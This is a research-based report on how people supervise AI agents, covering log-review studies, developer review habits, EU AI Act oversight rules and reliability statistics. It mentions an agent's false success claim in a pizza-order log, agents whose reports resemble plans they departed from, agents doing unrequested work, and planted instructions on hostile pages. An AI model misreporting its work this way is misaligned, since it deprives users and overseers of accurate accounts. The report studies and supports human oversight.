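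For the museum booking, two stops are probably enough if the agent is reasonably accurate. At the first, the agent would show a short plan with the date, the price limit and the latest acceptable time. At the second, just before payment, it would show the chosen slot, the number of tickets and any extras beside the original request. An agent as error-prone as the one in the worked example would justify a third stop after it chooses the date.

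## Checking the log after the task is finished

After the task is finished, the user can still look for mistakes that got past every checkpoint. The page has stopped changing, the log is complete, and there is time to compare the answer with the request. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people do this. The studies used Magentic-UI, a research agent that displays a written log beside the browser page and its screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

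### Pizza, tuna and the aquarium

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. They could edit the agent's plan, watch it work, take over, or come back later and read the log. The person and the agent together often finished with a wrong result:

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant to the cart | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
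| Work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

The marking was generous, since the researchers did not count three incomplete but reasonable recipe lists as wrong. They don't report how the agent would have done alone, so the table doesn't show how much the participants helped.

In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three added items, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. This is a false success claim, meaning the agent reported doing something it had not done. Opening the cart would have revealed the error, but reading the log more carefully would not have, because the log itself was wrong.

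The aquarium task asked how much two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save on four visits a year. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. The family would buy the five-year-old's ticket four times, so a guess $5 too high would add $20 to the apparent saving, and the total would still look plausible. Three of the six participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the correct answer.

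The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants found this out, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Ticket prices also varied by day. Of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, another the highest price and another the weekend price, so the right answer depended on the user.

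Many participants looked at the final answer and opened the log only if something seemed unlikely. This is a sensible way to catch absurd results, but it can miss plausible errors, such as an estimated ticket price. Others saw a problem and did nothing about it. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, said that this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway.

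### Why a reasonable process is weak evidence

Participants in the first study complained that the log was long and repetitive, so the second study tried three ways of condensing it. The researchers made the summaries by hand for finished runs. Participants judged whether each answer was right and could still open the full log. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study.

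The flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. The cited summary was a short text with links to screenshots. The third design listed the task's requirements and ticked those the agent had met. It then listed the assumptions behind the answer. For a question about the price of a museum membership, one assumption was that the family didn't want to bring guests.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
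|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 390 s |
| Cited summary | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 390 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 525 s |

(The percentages imply the counts.)

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they "could follow a similar process". But a wrong run usually follows a reasonable process too. In the museum booking, the flowchart would show "open the site, choose Saturday, select a slot, pay" whether the agent clicked the right Saturday or the wrong one.

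Suppose that half of an agent's answers are wrong, and that the process looks reasonable in 95% of the runs with right answers and 80% of the runs with wrong ones. If the process looks reasonable, the chance that the answer is wrong is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.46$$

The reader started at 50%, so they have learned almost nothing, although they may feel that they have checked.

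Looking at the process helped when the agent had left out a step. One participant saw that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, as the task required. So a flowchart can reveal a missing step, but usually not one that was done badly.

Links to evidence reassured people in a similar way. A participant who accepted a wrong answer wrote that they could see the information they would have relied on themselves. But the evidence came from the pages the agent had visited, and another participant pointed out that citations keep the reader following the steps the agent took. Some participants skipped screenshots when several supported the same point.

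The list of assumptions addresses this more directly, because each assumption suggests an alternative. It can also expose choices that the agent made for no good reason. For the Seattle Children's Museum, which shows all its prices on one page, Magentic-UI consistently assumed that the user was a Washington resident, but for the aquarium, where residents have to tick a box to get their price, it consistently assumed the opposite. A user who read only one of the answers would have no reason to suspect the contradiction.

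The ranking of the three designs is less certain than it looks in the table. Each design came with different tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the flowchart may have had harder tasks. People also spent over two minutes longer with the list and opened the full log more often. One person said the list had "torn apart" the context. The researchers realised only during the study that "insufficient information" was a valid judgment, and they counted it as correct for some tasks.

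### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list with the full log. Clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant line and screenshot, with the evidence highlighted. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had found nothing about it, or a red cross if the agent had found something that contradicted it.

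Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with this display and four with a close copy of Magentic-UI's display. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

| Measure | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
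| Average time when the person caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The counts in the first two rows are inferred from the published percentages and averages. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because participants rejected two fewer correct answers. They caught the same number of errors with either display.

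The paper gives its results as Hedges' *g*, which measures the difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

$$g = J \times \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{original}}}{s}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation, a measure of spread, and $J$ is a correction slightly below 1 for small samples. People who caught an error did so 41 seconds faster with the new display, and their times had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. That gives −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The effect on accuracy was 0.18, and the effect on confidence after missing an error was 0.85. Over all the answers, right and wrong, people answered only 12 seconds faster on average with the new display (*g* = −0.29).

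Most of these figures are very uncertain because there were only 12 participants. The 95% interval for the time saved on caught errors is about −1.5 to 0.1, so the true effect could be large or zero. The interval for confidence after a missed error is 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero. The calculation also appears to treat each judgment as coming from a different person, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

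The same applies to the errors caught. A result of 13 against 13 is compatible with a true difference of more than 25 percentage points in either direction, so the study can't show that a list of requirements and assumptions is useless. Small studies like this are better for finding out what goes wrong during review than for measuring how often it happens.

Participants seem to have lost a useful feeling of doubt with the new display. With the original, they were noticeably less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, but with the new one they were about equally confident in both cases. They therefore had less reason to go back and check after accepting a wrong answer.

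The green ticks may be partly responsible, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest. The researchers wrote the lists from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. A tick would be stronger evidence if it depended on a software check, such as comparing the date on the booking confirmation with the date in the request. In a real product another model would probably write the list, which could introduce further mistakes.

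Participants also concentrated on things with clear answers, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Many used the web to redo the task themselves, which could have hidden differences between the displays. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life, so they may have been more careful than usual.

### How developers review an agent's work

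Developers who use coding agents do this kind of checking as part of their jobs. Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 of these developers in July and August 2025 and found that they rarely watched their agents work. The developers mostly gave the agents small tasks and reviewed the results, and they talked about this review more than any other form of oversight.

How closely developers checked the agent's code depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line that would join a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know what it did. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

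Thorough review was slow because the developers hadn't written the code. One developer spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. Asking the agent to fix a problem also meant reviewing the work again, since the agent might have changed something else too.

So the developers relied on rules of thumb, such as judging the work by the plan. One developer said they looked at the plan and didn't care what the agent did "in between". This is risky. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents that stray furthest from their plans tend to write reports that resemble those plans. A developer could therefore find that the plan and the report agree and still be wrong about the work.

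Relying on tests is safer, because software runs the tests and records the results. But if the agent also wrote the tests, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. One interviewee thought people should take full responsibility for the tests and could then treat the code as a black box. Even good tests can miss silent defects that nobody anticipated.

Spot checks were also common. Developers skimmed the names of new functions, looked for important files the agent had overlooked, or read its summary of the changes. For large changes, one developer asked the agent to draw a diagram of how data moved through the code. The diagram could well expose a missing component, but like the flowchart, it can look right when the details are wrong.

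Developers tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident if the results were similar. Similar results are some evidence that the work is correct, but two agents can misread an ambiguous request in the same way.

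Dhanorkar and Passi regard these habits as necessary adaptations to agents that produce more than people can read. Twelve of the developers worked for one company, and the interviews don't show how many errors the developers missed with each habit. Testing is probably the best of the four habits for users of computer-use agents to copy, because it checks the result without relying on the agent's account. For a booking, users can similarly check the cart, the confirmation email and the bank statement. Each takes less time to read than the log, although none shows whether the agent missed a cheaper ticket.

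### Restarting from the step that went wrong

When several participants in the first Magentic-UI study came back to a run and found a mistake, they wanted to return to the faulty step, change it and let the agent continue from there. Zhou and colleagues assumed this was possible in their checkpoint calculations. With most coding agents, users have to either continue from the current state or restart the task.

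*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes VibeTrace, a tool for the coding agent OpenCode that lets users restart the agent from any earlier step. VibeTrace draws the log as a branching diagram, with one node for each action and failed actions in red. To restart, the user selects a node and writes a correction. The agent keeps the work done before that node and continues on a new branch, and the old one stays visible for comparison.

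One user asked for a web application that suggested meals, and the agent chose a visual style without asking him. He restarted from the point just before the agent began building, to keep their earlier discussion of the features, and told it to settle the design first. The agent then asked him several questions about style and produced a version he liked better.

In a test of the diagram, 20 people answered ten multiple-choice questions about recorded runs, half of them with VibeTrace and half with OpenCode's ordinary log:

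| Display | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode's log | 76% | 99.7 s |
| VibeTrace | 95% | 44.0 s |

Both differences were statistically significant and much larger than those in the third Magentic-UI study, but these participants had an easier job. They had to explain what the agent had done, find an error or identify its cause, whereas the Magentic-UI participants had to decide whether there was an error at all. VibeTrace's red nodes mark only actions that visibly failed, so a click on the wrong Saturday would look like any other step.

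The 20-person test didn't cover restarting. Eight expert users tried it during their tasks and generally liked the tool, but Yan and colleagues had no comparison group for them. In a separate benchmark, an automatic grader decided when the agent had failed, and the software restarted it with a stock hint. With lessons from those corrections, the agent's success rate on 20 later tasks rose from 65% to 68%, which is less than one extra task. None of these tests shows how well ordinary users choose the right step to restart from.

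Restarting is also harder for computer-use agents, because users can't restore a website to an earlier state as developers can with their files. If the agent has already paid for the museum tickets and is restarted from the calendar, it will book a second set instead of correcting the first booking.

### Catching an error and reconstructing one

These studies involve two uses of a log. One is to catch an error while the user can still correct it, for example before the museum's refund period ends. The other is to reconstruct what happened once somebody knows that something went wrong.

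A user checking for errors doesn't know whether there are any, and delegated the task to save time, so they need a short account of the result, the agent's assumptions and anything it failed to find. An investigator may have hours and starts with a specific question, such as why the company paid an invoice twice. The investigator needs the full sequence of actions, what the agent saw at each step, and who approved what.

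A display that suits one purpose can be poor for the other. Hiding routine clicks helps the user, but one of those clicks may be the cause the investigator is looking for. A company could also keep perfect records for years without anybody noticing a mistake in time to fix it. The Magentic-UI results suggest that people are unreliable at catching errors from a log, while VibeTrace's results suggest that a good diagram helps them explain errors once they know to look for them.

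### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules for both purposes, but they apply only to systems that it classes as high-risk. The oversight rules are in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a page with the law's text as of 27 July 2026. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this work must be able to:

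- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too readily (automation bias)
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

Reading the log the next day can't provide all of this, because a person can't stop a system that has already finished. The article requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but it doesn't require someone to watch every action. For some biometric identification systems, it also requires two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

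As adopted in 2024, the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). The companies that provide and use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26). For most systems, Article 12 lists the purposes the logs should serve, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system's operation, but not what each entry must contain. It is therefore unclear whether a record of click positions without screenshots would be enough for a computer-use agent.

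Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on its intended use, not just on its ability to click and type. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists employment, education, migration, biometrics and access to essential services among the fields that the rules cover. The rules would probably apply to an agent that screens job applicants for a company, but not to one that books museum tickets.

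These rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Its stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that will enforce the Act. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the change took effect on 27 July 2026.

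| Type of high-risk system | New starting date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in the listed fields, such as recruitment software | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates | 2 August 2028 |

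## What people learn from supervised early runs

Supervising an agent's first few tasks from start to finish is one way to learn how it tends to go wrong. A user who knows this can give better instructions, put checkpoints in the right places and know what to look for in the log. In the museum booking, a single run might show that the agent stops at the login page, counts 12:15 as morning, and books adult tickets unless the instruction mentions a child. The user can deal with all three before the next booking.

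### What users have picked up

People most easily learn where an agent hesitates, because it stops and asks. Anthropic's 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* used a model to classify the reasons Claude Code paused its work. In 35% of cases it stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, in 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and in 12% to ask for a missing password or other access. A user who sees the same question twice can answer it in the next instruction. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments, so an agent may need clarification even in a run where it asks nothing.

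An agent's assumptions can be hard to spot. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports on 31 people who had never used an agent. They used Operator or Manus, both general-purpose agents, for tasks such as planning a holiday or making slides. One participant asked for a presentation about bats and got a series of photographs with very little text, which would suit a speaker who already knew the subject. Another noticed that the agent had planned a trip without asking whether they wanted one bed or two. Both learned something they could put in their next prompt, though they could also have learned it from the finished result.

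Participants also learned how to word instructions, mostly by trial and error. Some gave the agent only the first step, planning to supply the rest later, and the agent treated that step as the whole job. Others wrote long opening prompts because they thought everything depended on the first message. One had expected to provide source material for the slides and was pleased that the agent did its own research. These lessons were incomplete and specific to the task.

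Watching was less useful for finding out which sites the agent fails on. Operator often got stuck on online presentation sites, possibly because the sites were blocking bots. Of the 31 participants, 14 had at least one operational problem of this kind. Operator usually froze without an error message, and many users didn't realise anything had failed. Some blamed their computer's security settings or their own mistakes, and didn't learn to keep the agent off that site.

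Experienced users turn what they learn from an agent's mistakes into rules. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and Passi had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave the agent entirely alone, because it would make a technical decision in one part of a project and a conflicting one hours later. Another found that after half an hour to an hour, the agent began doing things nobody had asked for. Developers responded by splitting work into smaller tasks, keeping a file of standing instructions, and listing things the agent must never delete. They rarely watched their agents live, so they probably learned much of this from reviewing bad results.

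An agent can also help its user write the rules. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes a system that schedules seminars by email. If a speaker asks to present by Zoom and no rule covers this, the system asks the user and saves the answer as a new rule. Ten people used it with simulated speakers on two consecutive days. One said that requests for funding or a new date had forced them to decide how to handle such requests.

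Participants' willingness to let the system send emails unchecked rose from about 3 to 4.3 on a seven-point scale, except for emails asking a speaker to clarify something, which usually fell outside the rules. The study measured how comfortable people felt but not whether they or their rules caught more mistakes. The system can also fail to detect that a situation is new. In a separate test of 100 scenarios, it was correct 93% of the time about whether it needed to ask.

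People who trust an agent with one task don't automatically trust it with another. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students do five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. The students trusted the agent least when it emailed a professor (3.10 out of 5), which was also when they most wanted to approve its actions (4.65). Some regretted delegating a task even though they rated the result a success, because the agent had acted without showing them first. An early run can therefore teach people when they want the agent to ask for approval, as well as what it can do.

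### Advice and expectations

Makers of computer-use agents often advise users to supervise early runs, as Anthropic did in its 2025 guidance for Claude in Chrome. In its current introduction to the extension, Anthropic suggests using the side panel to go through a task step by step "while you watch". It also tells users to save successful prompts as shortcuts, which they can schedule to run daily or weekly. Anthropic calls these "proven workflows" but doesn't say how many successful runs a workflow needs to count as proven.

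This is sensible advice, but Anthropic cites no test of whether people who follow it become better supervisors. The side panel also starts in automatic mode, which conflicts with the advice.

Users expect to supervise less as they gain confidence. A participant in the *DoubleAgents* study planned to "intervene more at first" and then let the agent act alone if it was consistently right. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. One had already started supervising less and was less happy about it: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Both participants described much the same behaviour, but the second saw it as a lapse. Whether it is reasonable depends on how strong the evidence from successful runs is and whether the user would have noticed the unsuccessful ones.

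### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's usage study compared newer and more experienced users of Claude Code. It covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025:

| Measure | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with fully automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

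Anthropic suggests that people move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. It says experienced users may also have better instincts about when to intervene.

Other explanations are also plausible. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input. At the time, Claude Code's default setting also required approval for every action, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a setting they never liked.

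People who approve automatically may also be more likely to keep using the product. To reach 750 sessions between 19 September and the study's publication on 18 February, a user had to average about five a day. Such heavy users may have behaved differently from the start. Suppose 100 people start using the product, and 20 always approve automatically while 80 never do. If all of the 20 but only 30 of the 80 keep using it, the rate of automatic approval rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their habits. The published curves group sessions by users' experience and don't show how individuals changed.

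The interruptions are also hard to interpret. About 32% were to supply missing technical context or a correction, but 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user had enough help to continue alone. Even experienced users let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more sceptical about the result, writing in a heading that experienced users "grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often".

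Anthropic employees intervened 5.4 times per session in August and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop in interventions is consistent with Claude needing less help, but it doesn't show whether employees got better at noticing when Claude needed help.

The usage study has no data on whether experienced users catch more errors or let fewer harmful actions through. Many new users also no longer start the way the study describes, now that Anthropic has made auto mode the default.

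### An experiment with silent defects

Dissanayake and colleagues measured whether people became better at catching an agent's mistakes. Their 36 participants, all with at least basic knowledge of Python, used a coding agent for six short tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with an error that made the supplied tests fail, and one with a defect that the tests didn't catch. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

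In one task, the agent wrote a billing program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done. They then resolved more of the silent defects:

| Silent-defect tasks | First round | Second round |
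|---|---|---|
| Any check beyond the supplied tests | 92% | 91% |
| Check of a risk specific to the task | 50% | 63% |
| Defect recognised | 31% | 54% |
| Defect resolved | 28% (10 of 36) | 51% (18 of 35) |
| Average confidence in the solution (1 to 5) | 4.17 | 4.09 |

People checked about as often in both rounds, but were better at recognising and resolving defects in the second. This improvement remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, which varied widely. Participants resolved 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another.

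The feedback may not explain all of the improvement. Every participant received it, so no group practiced without feedback for comparison. Participants also had good reason to become suspicious. One reported thinking, correctly, after the first round that "there might be a trap in the questions". A user of a mostly reliable agent would have less reason to think so.

Outside the laboratory, nobody tells users what they missed. A user who doesn't notice the agent booking museum tickets for the wrong Saturday will think the run succeeded, at least until they arrive. Early runs are therefore worth checking more thoroughly than later ones, by comparing the confirmation email with the original request even when everything seemed fine on screen.

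Participants' confidence was a poor guide to which tasks needed this extra check. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 silent defects they failed to resolve (79%). Seeing their first-round results barely lowered their confidence. The time they spent was a better guide. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though they presumably spent some of the extra time fixing the code.

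A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a single success may have restored people's trust.

The evidence for this is thin. The group with a correct task in between had only six people. Participants also caught 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure, so the 50% immediately afterwards could be chance. If the extra care had worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, not dropped to 9%. Some of the gap is therefore probably due to luck or differences between the people, even though it remained after the researchers adjusted for the tasks.

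### Knowing the task and knowing the agent

Programming skill predicted who found the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, but a study of 36 people could easily miss a modest effect.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a much larger study, found a similar pattern for success in general. It examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and had a model rate how well each user seemed to know the subject of the task. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with intermediate knowledge or better. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any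 code, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else.

The ratings partly measure supervision, because the model based them in part on what users asked Claude to verify and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Anthropic also couldn't observe whether anyone went on to use the code. But both studies suggest that knowing the work helps. Someone who has booked tickets on the museum's site by hand knows that it sells a family ticket and that the calendar starts on Monday. Someone who has only watched the agent might learn neither in ten runs, particularly if it never opens the family ticket page. Doing a task once by hand before delegating it may therefore be as useful as watching the agent do it several times, although neither study tested this.

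### What clean runs prove

Suppose a user watches 20 bookings and sees no mistakes. The arithmetic in this part is this report's own. If the runs are similar and independent, and the agent fails in each with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

After 20 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the agent's failure rate is 13.9%. The true rate could be higher, but an agent with a higher rate would complete 20 clean runs less than 5% of the time. An agent that fails on one booking in ten would still complete 20 without a failure about 12% of the time. The user would need 299 clean runs to bring the bound down to 1%.

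This assumes that the user notices every failure. If they notice only a share $s$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-sp)^n$, and the bound becomes

$$p_{\text{max}} = \frac{1 - 0.05^{1/n}}{s}$$

Over both rounds of the silent-defect experiment, participants resolved 28 of 71 defects, or 39%. The last column uses that figure:

| Runs with no failure noticed | Bound if the user notices every failure | Bound if the user notices 39% |
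|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | None |
| 10 | 25.9% | 66% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 35% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 7.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

After five runs, this less observant user can't rule out any failure rate, even 100%. After 20, the agent could still be getting one booking in three wrong. The user would need 759 runs to bound the failure rate at 1%, which is more bookings than most people make in a lifetime.

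The 39% is only a stand-in because it comes from silent defects in code, whereas a user would notice most failures that produce an error message. If the user notices 75% of failures, as participants did on the easiest coding task, the bound for 20 runs is about 19%. If the user notices only 8%, as on the hardest task, 20 runs provide no bound.

These bounds are also not estimates of the failure rate. A user with other evidence that the agent is good at such tasks can reasonably expect a rate well below 13.9%, but 20 clean runs alone don't justify that expectation.

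Early runs are much better at revealing common problems than at ruling out rare ones. A mistake that happens in 20% of runs has an 89% chance of occurring at least once in ten runs, while one that happens in 1% of runs has only a 10% chance. Even a user who notices only 39% of failures has a 56% chance of catching the more common mistake in those ten runs. Watching the first few tasks is therefore useful, but it isn't enough to conclude that the agent is safe.

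If the user sees a failure and rewrites the instruction, the earlier runs are only partial evidence about the new wording. One failure in 20 runs gives an upper bound of 21.6% on the failure rate for the old wording. The new wording may well be better, but the user has not yet seen it work.

### Why early results may not carry over

The calculation also assumes that later runs resemble earlier ones. Twenty bookings on quiet weekends show little about what the agent does when the morning slots have sold out. The runs may not be independent either. If the agent misreads dates only when a week spans two months, 20 mid-month runs will all avoid the error for the same reason.

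People also give agents harder work over time. Anthropic estimated from freelance prices that the average Claude Code session was worth 27% more in April 2026 than in October 2025. Over the same period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, such as deploying it or monitoring systems, rose from 14% to 21%. An agent's record on one kind of work is a poor guide to how it will do on another, and the students who trusted OpenClaw to find a deadline but not to email a professor seem to have understood this.

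The website can change without warning. If the museum moves its family ticket or adds an insurance checkbox, a saved prompt still contains the old instructions. A person would probably hesitate at an unfamiliar page, but the agent may choose a plausible option and continue.

Updates to the model or the product are similar, but they may affect every task at once. A newer model will probably make fewer mistakes overall, but it may interpret "morning" differently or stop asking a question that the user relied on. Watching a task again after such an update is worthwhile, even if it ran perfectly for months.

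Hostile pages are the hardest case, because an attacker can choose when and where the agent meets a planted instruction. Supervising runs on an honest museum site gives the user no practice at spotting a malicious review, and even a thousand clean runs there would not rule out a high success rate for such attacks. Watching may not help much either, because the supervisors in Tang and colleagues' study tended to look only at the parts of a page that the agent was using.

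Users can learn more from a few early runs by varying them deliberately. For the museum, they might try a date with no morning slots, a booking with a child, and a basket with an optional extra already ticked, stopping each run before payment. They know what the agent should do in each case, so they are more likely to notice if it does something else. Users still learn almost nothing about the overall failure rate from three such runs, but they see how the agent handles situations where it has to make a choice, which might never come up in 20 runs for ordinary Saturdays.

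## When running an agent unattended becomes risky

When nobody is watching, an error lasts until the agent fixes it, software blocks it or somebody finds it afterwards. Long tasks, vague instructions and untrusted pages make errors more likely. Errors last longer when they give no sign, and they do more harm when the agent has broad account access or takes irreversible actions.

### How errors build up over a long task

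Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps, and the errors are independent. The chance of a 50-step run without any error is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

This is pessimistic about the agent's chance of success, because some slips don't matter and the agent repairs others. If it repairs a share $r$ of its slips, the chance of finishing $n$ steps with nothing left unrepaired is $(1 - 0.01(1-r))^n$:

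| Share of slips repaired | 20 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 61% | 13% |
| Half | 90% | 78% | 37% |
| Four fifths | 96% | 90% | 67% |

Agents do change course when something isn't working. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) recorded an agent on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a widely used benchmark of desktop work. In 45% of the successful runs, the agent wrote a phrase such as "not working" or "different approach" at least once.

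Agents are poor at putting things back as they were. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) pushed agents off course during tasks the agents had previously completed, then let them continue. EvoCUA-32B, the best open-source agent tested, restored the earlier state less than 1% of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did better but were still limited. Telling agents to return to a particular earlier state raised the restoration rate by about 18 percentage points on average, so they could sometimes do this but seldom did so unprompted.

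The test was strict, requiring the screen to match the earlier one and the original remaining actions to complete the task when replayed. An agent that clicks the wrong Saturday can click the right one without restoring anything. Restoration matters more when an error leaves something behind, such as an overwritten file or a second pair of tickets in the basket. Adding a recovery step also brought little practical gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on OSWorld rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, which is within the variation between runs, and two weaker agents got slightly worse.

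A 1% rate of unrepaired errors is plausible for current agents. The agent that Kumar and colleagues studied took about 19 actions per task and fully completed 80.3% of the tasks. If its failures had been spread evenly over its actions, the rate would have been about 1.1% per action, and at that rate a 50-step task would have succeeded 56% of the time. The estimate is rough, partly because failed runs were 2.4 times as long as successful ones, and runs are sometimes long because the agent is already struggling.

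### What a 16-hour time horizon means

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model added to the chart in May 2026.

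Neither figure is a safe length for an unattended run. An agent still fails one in five tasks at its 80% horizon. METR warns that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act alone. Agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent left alone for an hour may do work that would take a person several hours.

METR fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of human task time. If $h$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

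$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Horizons of 16 and 3 hours imply that $\beta$ is about 0.83. Extending the curve to higher reliability gives much shorter tasks:

| Required success rate | Human task length on this curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 95% | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes |

The last two rows are extrapolations and shouldn't be taken literally. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. The 50% value is also a lower bound, since METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had. If the 50% horizon were higher and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the 95% horizon would be even shorter.

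The shape of the curve is uncertain too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human completion time. Difficulty barely changed across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, and both extrapolated rows fall in that range. An agent may therefore be only slightly more reliable on a 5-minute task than on a 25-minute one.

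Failures are also less random than the calculation with independent steps assumes. Among METR's tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. An agent may therefore be more reliable on a job that a user repeats than a 50% horizon suggests, because it may almost always get that particular job right. A few supervised runs would provide some evidence of whether it does.

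METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including computer use. It found that horizons grew similarly across areas but differed in length, so a 16-hour horizon in coding doesn't imply a 16-hour horizon in clicking through websites.

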